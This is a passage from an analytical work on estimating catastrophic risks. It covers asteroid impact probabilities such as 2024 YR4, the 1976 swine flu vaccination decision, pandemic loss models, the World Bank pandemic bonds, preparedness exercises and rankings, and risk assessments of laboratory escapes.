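One explosion is not enough to show which rate is right. The chance of exactly one such impact in 20 years is 37 per cent at the higher rate and 12 per cent at the lower, so Chelyabinsk favours the higher rate by only three to one. Brown and colleagues urge caution because the excess comes from single large events. They cite two others, a probable 1.5-megaton explosion in 1963 and Tunguska, each of which was also unlikely at the rate estimated from telescope observations. They also found that the usual formulas, which are based on nuclear tests, overestimate the blast from an object like Chelyabinsk. The older estimates may therefore have had too few small impacts and too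 much damage from each, errors that would partly cancel.

The 1993 chapter mentioned signs that there were more small asteroids than its smooth curve implied, but it kept the curve, which was sensible then because large impacts dominated the total risk. Once surveys had ruled out most of the risk from large asteroids, small ones made up a larger share of what remained, and the curve's error mattered more.

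Astronomers still disagree about the size of the gap. In Nesvorny's model, an object more than about 9 metres wide hits the Earth about every 30 years. This is near the low end of the range from fireballs, partly because small asteroids have orbits that make a collision more likely. *Decameter-sized Earth impactors* (2025) confirmed a significant discrepancy for objects around ten metres wide. It found no evidence of extra fragments from larger asteroids torn apart by gravity within the last 10,000 years, but it did find signs that telescopes miss objects on some kinds of orbit. *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. II* (September 2026) still described a tenfold difference with no agreed explanation, and considered whether comet-like objects might account for it.

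### The odds for a single asteroid

To estimate the chance that a newly found asteroid will hit the Earth, astronomers generate many orbits that fit the observations, project each one forward and count how many hit. In December 2004 this method gave a 2.7 per cent chance that Apophis, an asteroid more than 300 metres wide, would hit the Earth in 2029. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) reports that the alert lasted only a few days, until astronomers found Apophis in archived images taken three months before its discovery.

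Twenty years later a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA, describes how the estimated chance of an impact on 22 December 2032 changed. The estimate started at about 0.05 per cent, passed 1 per cent on 27 January 2025 and peaked on 18 February at 3.1 per cent according to NASA, 2.8 per cent according to the European Space Agency (ESA) and 2.3 per cent according to NEODyS, an Italian service. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) records the fall to 1.5 per cent the next day, then to 0.28 per cent, then to 0.004 per cent.

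A simple model shows how this can happen without anyone making a mistake. Imagine a line through the Earth containing all the places where the asteroid could be on the day. The Earth covers 13,000 km of it. The best estimate puts the asteroid 100,000 km from the Earth's centre, with a standard deviation of σ km. The chance of a hit is approximately

P = 13,000 / (σ√(2π)) × e^(−100,000² / (2σ²)).

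New observations make σ smaller. The table also gives the chance for an asteroid whose best estimate lies exactly on the Earth.

| Uncertainty σ (km) | Best estimate 100,000 km away | Best estimate on the Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 300,000 | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| 100,000 | 3.1% | 5.2% |
| 50,000 | 1.4% | 10% |
| 25,000 | 0.007% | 21% |

In the middle column, the best estimate stays the same throughout. The chance of impact rises at first because the Earth fills more of the shrinking region of possible asteroid positions, then falls sharply once that region no longer reaches the Earth. Early on, the asteroid that will miss looks almost the same as the one that may hit, so the estimated chance should rise for both. ESA (2025) told the public in January, before the peak, that such estimates often rise and then quickly drop to zero.

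The rise is typical only of asteroids that make the news. If a probability is well calibrated, the average of the values it might take tomorrow equals its value today, because a forecaster who expected it to rise should already have raised it. So at most one in 20 of the asteroids that start at 0.05 per cent can ever reach 1 per cent, and the probabilities for the others fall without making the news.

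Forecasts can be checked for consistency because an impact probability should equal the average of the values it is expected to take later. In mid-January, Davide Farnocchia of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory simulated future observations of the asteroid 2024 YR4 and found a 70 per cent chance that its impact probability would pass 1 per cent. This result implies that the probability should already have been at least 0.7 per cent. NASA's calculation still gave about 0.5 per cent on 21 January, while ESA and NEODyS soon had 0.99 and 0.89 per cent respectively. The simulation and NASA's published figure may have used slightly different assumptions. In early February, Farnocchia told other astronomers in *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (2025) that the probability would probably drop below 0.1 per cent but could exceed 20 per cent in the worst case.

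### The Moon, and tests of calibration

As the estimated probability of an Earth impact fell, the estimated probability of a lunar impact rose from 0.8 per cent in February 2025 to about 4 per cent by June. By then the asteroid was too faint to observe, and most astronomers expected to wait until 2028 to learn whether it would hit the Moon. *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta* (2025) examined whether debris from a lunar impact could endanger satellites.

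De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues found 2024 YR4 with the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026 (*JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, 2026). We can use their figures to repeat the earlier calculation with real numbers. Along one axis, the old orbit put the asteroid at −269,000 km with a standard deviation of 23,000 km. It would hit the Moon only if it were between −260,500 and −257,870 km, which had a probability of about 4 per cent. The new position is −280,610 km with a standard deviation of 720 km, so the impact range is now 28 standard deviations away. The asteroid will pass about 22,900 km from the Moon's centre, and it has no chance of hitting the Earth in the next hundred years.

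The telescope found the asteroid half a standard deviation from its predicted position, so the stated uncertainty was reasonable in this case. In *2024 YR4*, Deen and Lam (2026) identified what may be the asteroid in archived images from 2016. If they are right, it will pass 22,001 km from the Moon, close to the Webb result. Observers can confirm the identification in 2028.

Astronomers have had far too few alerts to test directly whether 1 per cent alerts come true 1 per cent of the time. Farnocchia's slides suggest an indirect test. Objects the size of 2024 YR4 hit the Earth about once in 5,000 years, so if one in 100 alerts at 1 per cent ends in an impact, such an alert should come about once in 50 years. There have been two in the past 25 years, counting the larger Apophis. The expected number was 0.5, and the chance of two or more was 9 per cent. This is hardly evidence of a fault, especially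 since astronomers with better telescopes are still working through a backlog of asteroids with possible impacts decades away. Anyone repeating the test should count each asteroid when it first passes 1 per cent, because using the peak, which was 3.1 per cent for 2024 YR4, would select the forecast that was furthest from the eventual answer.

Impact predictions for small objects can be checked within hours. In October 2008 astronomers found 2008 TC3, a rock about four metres wide, less than a day before it hit the atmosphere over Sudan, where they had predicted it would. They have correctly predicted several more impacts since. These cases test the orbit calculations when the probability of impact is close to 100 per cent, but not when it is 1 per cent. *A Bayesian Approach to Prioritizing the Follow-Up of Near-Earth Objects* (2026) describes a proper calibration test for a related forecast,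 the chance that a newly detected moving object is a near-Earth asteroid. Telescopes detect enough moving objects for such a test to work.

### Exercises and a real alert

Before 2024 YR4, governments had practised for an impact mainly in exercises. In April 2024 NASA and FEMA held a tabletop exercise about an invented asteroid with a 72 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 14 years. Astronomers would not be able to observe it again for seven months, so participants had to decide whether to start preparing a space mission or wait. Many wanted to send a spacecraft to look at the asteroid, but they doubted that governments would pay for one before the threat was more certain.

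The real alert came nine months later, at a much lower probability of impact. Officials had agreed on thresholds years earlier, so they did not have to argue about whether to tell anyone. The International Asteroid Warning Network warns of any object wider than 10 metres whose chance of impact exceeds 1 per cent. On 29 January 2025 it notified the United Nations for the first time outside an exercise, and NASA included the sentence "This is not an exercise" in its messages to other American agencies.

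2024 YR4 also met the criteria for planning a deflection mission, which are a width of more than 50 metres and a greater than 1 per cent chance of impact within 50 years. The international group responsible for such planning nevertheless decided on 5 February that specific recommendations were premature, and set a review for late April or early May, when the asteroid would fade from view. That decision was good, and would have been even if the estimated chance of impact had kept rising, because waiting three months did little harm when the possible impact was nearly eight years away. TEPCO also waited for more evidence about tsunamis, but had no date by which to expect it. An exercise that begins with a 72 per cent chance of impact gives little practice in deciding whether to wait for more evidence.

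The alert over 2024 YR4 exposed more ordinary problems. Borzych found that the astronomers who measure an asteroid's size and composition, unlike those who track orbits, did not usually watch the risk lists, so they missed the best days for observing it. The asteroid was within range of the only suitable radar until 29 December, when its risk rating was just starting to rise. According to the radar astronomer Lance Benner, the larger Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico, which collapsed in 2020, would probably have ruled out an impact early on, and there would have been no alert. When another asteroid, 2025 FA22, briefly joined the risk list in April 2025, NASA's staff tried out an automatic alert and the warning network tested a shared channel for observers.

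It is harder to say how much the exercises helped. Borzych credits decades of investment in telescopes and institutions, and nobody can compare the response with one by people who hadn't rehearsed. The thresholds and contact lists clearly worked, but officials could have agreed on them without an exercise.

### Why this case is favourable

Astronomers could forecast 2024 YR4 well because they knew the physics. Large asteroids are also few enough to count, and they stay in orbits that astronomers can follow for centuries. Estimates of the number of ten-metre asteroids, which are poorly counted, still differ by up to a factor of ten, even though astronomers can check the estimates against fireballs. The death estimates in the hazard curve remain little better than guesses, because they depend on how societies would respond to a global crop failure.

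New observations were also quick and inexpensive to make. At least 63 observatories contributed more than 500 observations of 2024 YR4, which reduced its estimated chance of hitting the Earth from a peak of 3.1 per cent to almost nothing within a week. Early errors did little harm because astronomers could correct them long before anyone had to launch a spacecraft. A comet first seen a year before impact would leave much less time for corrections, even though its orbit obeys the same physics.

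## Pandemic planning before COVID-19

Nobody can track the next pandemic the way astronomers track an asteroid. When US health officials judged the danger from a new influenza virus in early 1976, they had evidence from one outbreak at an army camp, which they could compare with the pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968.

### The swine flu decision of 1976

In January 1976 recruits at Fort Dix in New Jersey came down with flu, and one who had refused to go to hospital died after an overnight hike. The Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that he and three others had swine flu, a type that experts blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. Blood tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught it. By March, investigators had found 13 men who had fallen ill, all at Fort Dix, and no spread between people anywhere else in the world.

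The next administration's health secretary asked two Harvard professors to find out what the government had done with this evidence. Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *The Swine Flu Affair*, reconstructed the decision from files and interviews. On 10 March the CDC's outside vaccine advisers agreed that a pandemic was possible. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading influenza specialist, thought it very likely. Most of the others privately put the chance between 2 and 20 per cent, but they never argued about these figures at the meeting and revealed them only in later interviews. Few expected anything as severe as 1918, though nobody could rule it out.

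Three days later the CDC's director, David Sencer, wrote in a memo that there was a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and recommended vaccinating 213 million people in three months. The health secretary, David Mathews, asked an official for the probability and was told it was "unknown". Mathews took this to mean more than zero, which he thought was enough to justify acting, because no government could later tell voters that it had judged the odds too low. The same day he wrote to the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". He had apparently doubled the 1918 death toll to account for population growth.

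Neustadt and Fineberg point out that the advisers' figures may have applied separately to spread and to severity, and that a 2 per cent chance of a 2 per cent chance is very small. The combined chance is 1 in 2,500, which gives an expected toll of 400 using Mathews's figure of a million deaths. If both chances were 20 per cent, the expected toll would be 40,000. These calculations leave out milder pandemics and don't settle whether to vaccinate, but a hundredfold difference between estimates would have given the advisers something specific to discuss.

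One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked at what point they would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead, but nobody answered. Sencer's staff had already dismissed stockpiling, because a vaccine takes two weeks to work and air travellers could spread the virus across the country in less time. This was a fair argument for vaccinating early, but it did not establish what evidence would justify stopping the programme. Sencer's memo also combined the decision to produce the vaccine with the decision to inject it. Manufacturers needed an answer within two weeks so that they could buy eggs in which to grow the vaccine, but the decision to inject it could have waited until the summer.

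Vaccination began on 1 October, but the pandemic never came. Clinics had vaccinated more than 40 million people by 16 December, when officials suspended the programme over reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysis that is occasionally fatal.

That outcome is consistent with the advisers' private odds, since even at 20 per cent a pandemic was unlikely. The stronger criticism is of how they reached the decision. In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg advise a health secretary to make experts state probabilities, because two people who give different numbers have to explain why. They expected doctors to refuse, as Sencer had proudly done, so they suggested asking Alexander's question instead: what evidence would make us change course, and to what? The government could, for instance, have manufactured the vaccine at once and started injections only after a second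 outbreak of a stated size.

Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, replied that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to underreact. They added that the CDC had deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic in its presentation. This seems inconsistent with Sencer's memo, which gave the pandemic's American death toll in its second numbered fact. They conceded that the decision to start vaccinating on the basis of the Fort Dix outbreak alone deserved serious debate.

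The experts were confident partly because of a theory that pandemics come at regular intervals. Kilbourne had told newspaper readers in February that they came every eleven years, so the next was due in 1979, but he based this on the two intervals between the pandemics of 1946, 1957 and 1968. A mild "Russian flu" arrived in 1977, but the next influenza pandemic was in 2009.

### Average losses and the weight of 1918

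Four decades later, economists were willing to state the odds. In *Pandemic risk*, Fan, Jamison and Summers (2018) drew a risk curve like Kaplan and Garrick's for annual deaths, with the area under the curve equal to the expected number of deaths per year. For moderate pandemics they used the record since the 1700s, in which six influenza pandemics each killed between 0.03 and 0.08 per cent of humanity, equivalent to 2 to 6 million people today. For severe ones they used an insurance model's estimate of a 0.5 to 1 per cent annual chance of an outbreak on the scale of 1918. They estimated 720,000 expected deaths and about $500 billion in expected losses a year. Most of the losses were the value they assigned to the lives.

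How well this estimate agrees with history depends almost entirely on whether the count includes the 1918 pandemic, which killed at least 1.1 per cent of the world's people. The same share today would be about 80 million deaths, or 800,000 a year over a century. The pandemics of 1957 and 1968, also scaled to today's population and averaged over 1920 to 2019, together come to no more than about 120,000 deaths a year. *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* criticises another estimate, of 3.3 million deaths a year, because including 1918 raises it almost tenfold, even though doctors then had no antibiotics to treat the pneumonia that followed the flu.

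Fan and colleagues expected a virus like that of 1918 to appear once in 100 to 200 years and to kill between 21 and 33 million people if it appeared today. The toll of COVID-19 was within that range. *Global health 2050* (Jamison, Summers and colleagues, 2024) put excess deaths at just over 26 million by May 2023. But Fan and colleagues had modelled only influenza, and advised governments to focus their preparations most strongly on it. Most of the insurance industry's scenarios also concerned new influenza viruses, according to *Covid-19*, a study of insurability.

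The 2024 report, which Fan also co-wrote, used a newer simulation that gives 2.5 million expected deaths a year, 0.9 million of them from coronaviruses. The influenza share more than doubled, to 1.6 million, though no influenza pandemic had occurred in the meantime. Changes in the modelling therefore affect the estimate at least as much as new evidence does. The simulation gives a 2 to 3 per cent chance each year of a pandemic that kills 25 million or more. That rate implies two or three such pandemics since 1918, which fits the two that occurred, but the modellers already knew about both.

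Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, collected data on 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They excluded later ones because vaccines and drugs had changed their course, and measured intensity as deaths per thousand people per year. Severe epidemics were only moderately rarer than mild ones. At the upper end of the intensity range, doubling the intensity lowers the probability by about 40 per cent.

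"Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics" estimated that a pandemic as intense as COVID-19, measured by its 2.5 million reported deaths a year, should occur once every 59 years on average, a yearly chance of 1.7 per cent. The interval rises to 209 years for a pandemic with eight times as many deaths, the paper's assumption for how bad COVID-19 might have been without lockdowns and quarantines. The much-quoted 38 per cent chance of living through "a pandemic similar to COVID-19" is the chance of this more severe, hypothetical pandemic occurring during a 100-year lifetime.

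Reported COVID-19 deaths, however, were far below the true toll. With 26 million deaths over 40 months, the pandemic killed about one person per thousand a year, three times the intensity Marani and colleagues used. At that higher intensity, their curve gives one such pandemic in about 130 years, or 0.8 per cent a year, which implies a 44 per cent chance of at least one between 1946 and 2020. The chance was 72 per cent at one in 59 years and 30 per cent at one in 209, so the arrival of COVID-19 is compatible with all three rates. For a pandemic as intense as that of 1918, Marani and colleagues give one in 400 years at present. The insurance model behind Fan and colleagues' estimate makes such a pandemic two to four times as frequent.

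### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

In 2017 the World Bank used estimates of this kind to price $320 million of bonds and $105 million of similar swaps, all running until July 2020. Investors earned high interest but would lose some or all of their money to the world's poorest countries if an outbreak met certain conditions. Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112*, an entry in a trade directory, gives the modelled probability of a payout as 4.92 per cent for the class of bonds that covered influenza and coronaviruses, and 9.44 per cent for a riskier class that covered coronaviruses, Ebola and several other diseases.

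Such figures are normally annual, and if these were, the two classes together implied at most two qualifying outbreaks in 14 years. *Consider inequality*, written early in the pandemic, reports that two outbreaks since 2006 would have qualified. This match is a weak test because the designers had used historical data to set the conditions, but it gives no reason to think the probabilities were badly wrong.

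The payout conditions caused the trouble. According to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020), the bonds could pay out only if at least 12 weeks had passed since the start of the outbreak, at least 250 people had died in eligible countries, more than one country had 20 deaths, and cases were growing exponentially. Ebola had killed almost 1,400 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC) by June 2019 and had crossed into Uganda, yet the bonds never paid out for it. A cash fund that did not depend on the bonds gave $61.4 million for two Ebola outbreaks in the DRC.

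On 9 April 2020 the firm that checked the payout conditions found that COVID-19 was not growing fast enough in the eligible countries to trigger a payout. A week later it found that the growth condition had been met on 31 March, and the bonds and swaps paid $195.84 million to 64 countries. This was the maximum for a coronavirus, while an influenza pandemic could have released up to $275 million. The payout exceeded the $107.2 million that donors had paid in premiums.

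The World Bank notes in its defence that the poorest countries had only 0.62 per cent of the world's reported cases when the bonds paid. Meenan, in *The future of pandemic financing*, answers that those 4,653 cases came from 59 countries, so the danger had been clear much earlier, and that slightly different case reports might have prevented any payout. To show how expensive delay can be, *The devil's in the detail* cites a comparison with the 2014 Ebola outbreak, when the estimated cost of an effective response rose from $5 million to $490 million in about the time a payout takes. Lawrence Summers, a co-author of the 2018 loss estimate and a former chief economist of the World Bank, called the scheme "an embarrassing mistake", and the Bank did not renew it.

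### Britain's two scenarios

The 2017 edition of Britain's National Risk Register covered the danger in two separate entries. It rated pandemic influenza among the gravest risks to the country, with a reasonable worst case in which half the population fell ill and up to 750,000 people died, equivalent to 2.5 per cent of the sick in a population of 60 million. The other entry, for emerging infectious diseases, assumed several thousand cases and up to 100 deaths.

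COVID-19 belonged under the second heading, and by the end of 2023 it had killed more than 230,000 people in the United Kingdom, over 2,000 times the 100 deaths given there. The planners had reasoned from recent outbreaks such as SARS, a coronavirus disease that spread in 2003. As Jamison and colleagues explain, SARS killed about a tenth of its patients, but people rarely passed it on before they had symptoms, so health workers could trace and isolate cases and ended the outbreak within six months. Even without predicting COVID-19, the planners could have seen how much their figure depended on the virus rarely spreading before symptoms appeared.

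The influenza scenario was large enough to cover the COVID-19 pandemic, but the plan that went with it was weak. In its 2011 influenza strategy, the government said that stopping the spread of a pandemic virus would be impossible and that trying would waste resources. Officials therefore stockpiled antiviral drugs and planned for excess deaths, but not for mass testing, large-scale contact tracing or a lockdown.

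### What the exercises rehearsed

Five exercises in the four years before the pandemic became well known after it.

| Exercise | Date | Invented outbreak | Assumed scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice (England) | February 2016 | MERS, a coronavirus disease, brought in by travellers | dozens of cases |
| Cygnus (UK) | October 2016 | new influenza, in its seventh week | 200,000 to 400,000 UK deaths |
| Clade X (US) | May 2018 | engineered virus released by terrorists | 150 million deaths worldwide in 20 months |
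| Crimson Contagion (US) | January to August 2019 | influenza that travellers carried from China | 586,000 US deaths |
| Event 201 (US) | October 2019 | new coronavirus from pig farms in Brazil | 65 million deaths worldwide in 18 months |

Exercise Alice was the smallest exercise and, in hindsight, the most useful. Health officials discussed how to trace the contacts of MERS patients, whether to make those contacts isolate, and whether hospitals had enough protective equipment and staff trained to use it. They asked for a study of how South Korea had handled its 2015 MERS outbreak. Their report was not made public until 2021. Britain had no large-scale contact-tracing system at the start of 2020.

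Cygnus involved more than 900 people over three days. Its report concluded that Britain's plans and capacity could not cope with a severe pandemic, and singled out social care, where officials were unsure how care homes would take patients discharged from hospital. In response, the government drafted emergency legislation that it later used for the Coronavirus Act 2020. But it had not finished acting on most of the report's 22 detailed lessons when the COVID-19 pandemic began, partly because ministers had moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

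Crimson Contagion, run by the federal health department with 12 states, was the closest American equivalent. Participants could not agree which federal agency was in charge, states did not know how to request supplies, and American manufacturers could not make enough masks or ventilators. The draft report was dated October 2019, so officials had only a few months to act on it before the same problems appeared in March 2020.

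The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a research centre in Baltimore, ran the pandemic exercises Clade X and Event 201, the latter with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation. Former officials and executives played the decision-makers. After Clade X, the organisers called for the ability to produce vaccines against a new virus within months. Their recommendations from Event 201 urged governments and companies to plan together for supplies, travel and false information. They published these in January 2020, after the COVID-19 outbreak had begun.

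Event 201 featured a coronavirus that people with mild symptoms could spread, and conspiracy theorists treated its resemblance to COVID-19 as proof of foreknowledge. The organisers issued a statement that month explaining that they had made no prediction. The resemblance is less surprising given that two coronaviruses had caused deadly outbreaks since 2002 and that governments and research centres had held many other exercises. Two of the five exercises in the table used a coronavirus. The influenza exercises also produced the lessons about masks and unclear responsibilities, so those lessons did not depend on choosing the right virus.

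### The Inquiry and the single scenario

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, published in July 2024, that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It criticised planners for relying on a single reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk, and for planning to manage the deaths in the influenza scenario rather than prevent them. It recommended assessing a range of scenarios for each kind of danger, including how one emergency could set off others, and holding a national pandemic exercise at least every three years.

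The government had chosen a single scenario for each risk so that risks could be compared. Planners could have used the figure of 750,000 deaths to rank influenza against floods and still asked what they would do if a virus spread more slowly, had no existing drug against it, or could be spread by people without symptoms.

In its reply of January 2025, the government agreed that it should consider a wider range of scenarios and pointed to changes it had already made. The 2023 register had replaced the influenza entry with one for a pandemic of any origin, and had added short descriptions of variations to its entries. But the main scenario still uses the influenza entry's assumptions that half the population falls ill and 2.5 per cent of those who fall ill die, which now gives 840,000 deaths. In autumn 2025 the government held a national rehearsal, Exercise Pegasus, based on an invented enterovirus,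 a type of virus that none of the five earlier exercises had used.

### Ranking countries by preparedness

Before 2020, many officials believed that Britain was among the best-prepared countries in the world, and a new ranking in October 2019 seemed to confirm it. The Global Health Security Index, produced by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (a Washington non-profit), the Johns Hopkins centre and the Economist Intelligence Unit, scored 195 countries on 140 questions about laboratories, plans, hospitals and political conditions. The United States came first with 83.5 out of 100 and Britain second with 77.9. The average score was about 40, and the index warned that no country was fully prepared.

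Both countries then had high death rates. Jamison and colleagues estimate that New Zealand, ranked 35th, had under 1 per cent more deaths than normal over the whole emergency, compared with 13 per cent for the world. Abbey and colleagues (2020) found that the index did not predict how well rich countries handled the first months of the pandemic. Aitken and colleagues (2020) found that countries with higher scores reported more deaths.

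Comparing scores with reported deaths is biased against the index, because high-scoring countries tend to have older populations and to count their dead more completely. Ledesma and colleagues (2023), a team that included one of the index's leaders, used excess deaths and adjusted for age. They found that higher scores were associated with lower mortality, although the United States still had much higher mortality than its score implied. A larger 2022 study in *The Lancet* also adjusted for age but found no such link for preparedness scores. It found that people's trust in their government and in one another predicted infection rates better.

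The Global Health Security Index team replied that the index measured the tools a country possessed and could not predict whether its leaders would use them, and that the United States had scored poorly on access to health care and public confidence in government. Both points are true, but politicians quoted the overall score, in which strong laboratories could offset those weaknesses. In February 2020 President Trump held up the ranking at a press conference as evidence that the country was ready.

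## Estimates of laboratory accidents that could start an outbreak

Two American disputes concerned the chance that a laboratory would start an outbreak. In the first, successive assessments of one planned laboratory differed by a factor of about a thousand. In the second, estimates by scientists writing in the same journal differed by a factor of more than a million.

### The Kansas animal-disease laboratory

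Foot-and-mouth disease spreads quickly among cattle, pigs and sheep. American scientists had studied it for decades on Plum Island, off the coast of New York, when the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) decided to replace the ageing laboratory there with a new one in Manhattan, Kansas, in a major cattle-producing region. Congress withheld the construction money until DHS had assessed the risk of an escape and the National Research Council had reviewed the assessment.

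DHS concluded in 2010 that the laboratory posed an "extremely low risk" compared with the disease arriving from elsewhere. The National Academies' *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Concluding Remarks* explains that DHS had never estimated the risk from elsewhere, so it had no basis for the comparison. DHS had also failed to calculate the total risk over the laboratory's planned 50-year life. Its own figures implied a nearly 70 per cent chance that an escape would infect animals outside, at a cost of $9 billion to $50 billion. The Academies' reviewers thought the true risk could well be higher.

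In February 2012 DHS published a revision, which Congress had also ordered the council to review. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) gives the new result as 0.11 per cent over 50 years, or 1 in 46,000 a year. Comparing the two percentages understates the change, because a probability cannot rise above 100 per cent however often accidents happen. If the annual rate λ is constant, the 2010 figure means that

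1 − e^(−50λ) = 0.70, so λ ≈ 0.024,

or one outbreak in about 42 years. The revised rate is some 1,100 times lower.

| | 2010 assessment | 2012 revision |
|---|---|---|
| State of the design | 15% complete | 65% complete |
| Chance over 50 years | nearly 70% | 0.11% |
| Equivalent annual rate | 1 in 42 | 1 in 46,000 |
| Leading causes | workers carrying the virus out in their airways, or on clothing and equipment | earthquakes and tornadoes |
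| Annual rate from day-to-day operation alone | 1 in 42 | about 1 in a million |

The last row follows from DHS's finding in 2012 that natural disasters were about 20 times more likely to release the virus than accidents during normal operation. The estimated risk from normal operation had therefore fallen by a factor of more than 20,000 in two years, to one in a million, the same figure that the AEC's advisers had found reassuring in 1950.

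### Better design and better assumptions

Improvements to the design accounted for some of the fall in calculated risk. The 2010 reviewers had objected that the designers were leaving out duplicate air filters to save money. DHS then added duplicate systems for exhaust air and waste, and strengthened the containment areas against tornadoes. The second committee confirmed in the National Research Council's *Evaluation of Design, Operations, and Response Planning* that the new plans dealt with the design problems the first had raised. But the tornado protection did not lower the calculated risk, because DHS's analysts ignored the strengthening and assumed that any wind above a certain speed would release all the virus available.

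A new rule on respirators also had a limited effect. About half of the 70 per cent risk estimated in 2010 came from a scenario in which workers wore no respirators, whereas the revision assumed that they always would. Even perfect respirators would only have halved the annual rate, leaving a 45 per cent chance over 50 years, so most of the reduction must have come from other changes.

The committee thought much of the underestimate came from optimistic assumptions about people. DHS's analysts assumed that respirators would fail 2.5 per cent of the time, a tenth of the rate a published study had found for poorly fitting ones, reasoning that the laboratory would require a good fit. In at least one pathway, they also assumed, with little justification, that staff would make several times fewer mistakes than similarly skilled workers in similar laboratories. The National Research Council found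 that the human error rates appeared to come from neither published research nor experience, and said that DHS should have looked for data from comparable laboratories.

Errors from optimistic inputs multiply, as errors from overcautious inputs did in NASA's Apollo analysis. If four probabilities in a chain are each ten times too low, their product is 10,000 times too low. DHS's analysts called their inputs conservative, but they did not thoroughly test how the result changed with each input, so readers could not tell how far the errors had multiplied.

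The analysts also treated all events as independent, which ruled out common-cause failures. They treated each safety system as either fully working or broken, so the calculation left out cases such as a filter losing some of its efficiency unnoticed. They compiled their list of 142 events by asking experts. The National Research Council called the list nearly complete but noted that the event trees left out power failures, which had been central to the Fukushima accident the year before.

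Another fault was that DHS's analysts ran the model with low, middle and high inputs, then combined the results with weights of 5, 90 and 5 per cent. The committee called this ad hoc and inconsistent with the mathematics of probability. The method resembles the square root that Lewis and colleagues had mocked in the Reactor Safety Study. Suppose a quantity has a 5th percentile of 1, a median of 10 and a 95th percentile of 100. The rule gives an average of 14, but if the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, the true average is about 27. The rule misses much of the contribution from rare, very bad cases, which are the reason for doing the assessment.

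But the committee thought DHS had greatly overestimated the danger from earthquakes, partly by using a kind of ground shaking that matters little for a low building. Correcting that error alone would have lowered the total estimate further, while correcting the human error rates would have raised it. DHS had therefore probably got the ranking of causes wrong as well as the total, and a manager who trusted that ranking would have spent money on the structure instead of on training. The first committee had agreed with DHS's 2010 conclusion that human error was the most likely cause of an escape.

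The 70 per cent figure may have been wrong too. Laboratories elsewhere did not require respirators for this work, because experiments with a couple of strains had shown that showering and changing clothes were enough to stop workers spreading the virus. If that holds more generally, the scenario behind half of the 2010 figure was too pessimistic. But the 2010 assessment left out the daily cleaning of animal pens, which the first committee considered one of the most important ways the virus might escape.

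The second committee accepted the use of event trees and praised the revision as a substantial improvement, but still judged it "technically inadequate in critical respects". It did not propose its own probability. According to KCUR, a Kansas City radio station, the committee's chair, Greg Baecher, told reporters that whether the laboratory was safe enough to build was a political or policy decision. DHS replied that the revision's low figure reflected better design and operating plans, and that it would address the committee's questions about assumptions as its assessments continued.

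### No operating record yet

DHS had planned to open the laboratory in October 2020. It reported that construction was complete in May 2022, at a cost of $1.25 billion, and handed the building to the Department of Agriculture in February 2024. The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Suitability of the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility's Design* (2026) found that the laboratory was still working at only the lowest two of the four biosafety levels. It lacked the registration needed to handle the most dangerous agents, so neither estimate has been tested.

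An outside review in 2023 found no major exceptions in the design and construction. But it listed 5 failures, 117 inconclusive results and 57 missing results in the records of commissioning, the check that a building's systems work as intended. The Department of Agriculture expected to finish commissioning the third level by the end of 2026 and the repairs by June 2027. These problems matter for the 2012 figure because, as the committee had warned, it applied only if DHS built, funded and ran the laboratory as the analysts assumed. They are not evidence of an escape, and the registration rules kept dangerous agents out of the building while it was unready.

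Even after the laboratory opens, decades without an escape would be only weak evidence for the lower rate. Ten years without an escape would have a probability of 79 per cent at the 2010 rate and nearly 100 per cent at the 2012 rate. Fifty years without one would favour the 2012 rate by only about three to one. A single escape in the first ten years would favour the 2010 rate by about a thousand to one.

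USDA says the design incorporated every recommendation from the earlier risk assessments. The duplicate filters were worth having under either probability estimate, so the reviews were useful even though they never produced a figure both sides accepted.

### Lipsitch and Inglesby against Fouchier

In 2012 two research teams published studies reporting that they had altered H5N1 bird flu, which rarely passes between people, so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam led one of the teams. Supporters hoped the work would help prevent a pandemic by helping health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Critics feared that a laboratory worker could become infected and start a pandemic.

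Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, whose research centre later ran Event 201, estimated that danger in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). They multiplied two factors:

P(pandemic per laboratory-year) = P(a worker is infected) × P(the infection spreads widely).

One estimate multiplies the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that such an infection starts a pandemic. American records from 2004 to 2010 show four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years at the second-highest biosafety level, or 0.2 per cent per laboratory-year. Models of how outbreaks begin give a range of 5 to 60 per cent for the second probability. The product is between about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 per laboratory-year, so ten laboratories working for ten years would have a 1 to 10 per cent chance of starting a pandemic.

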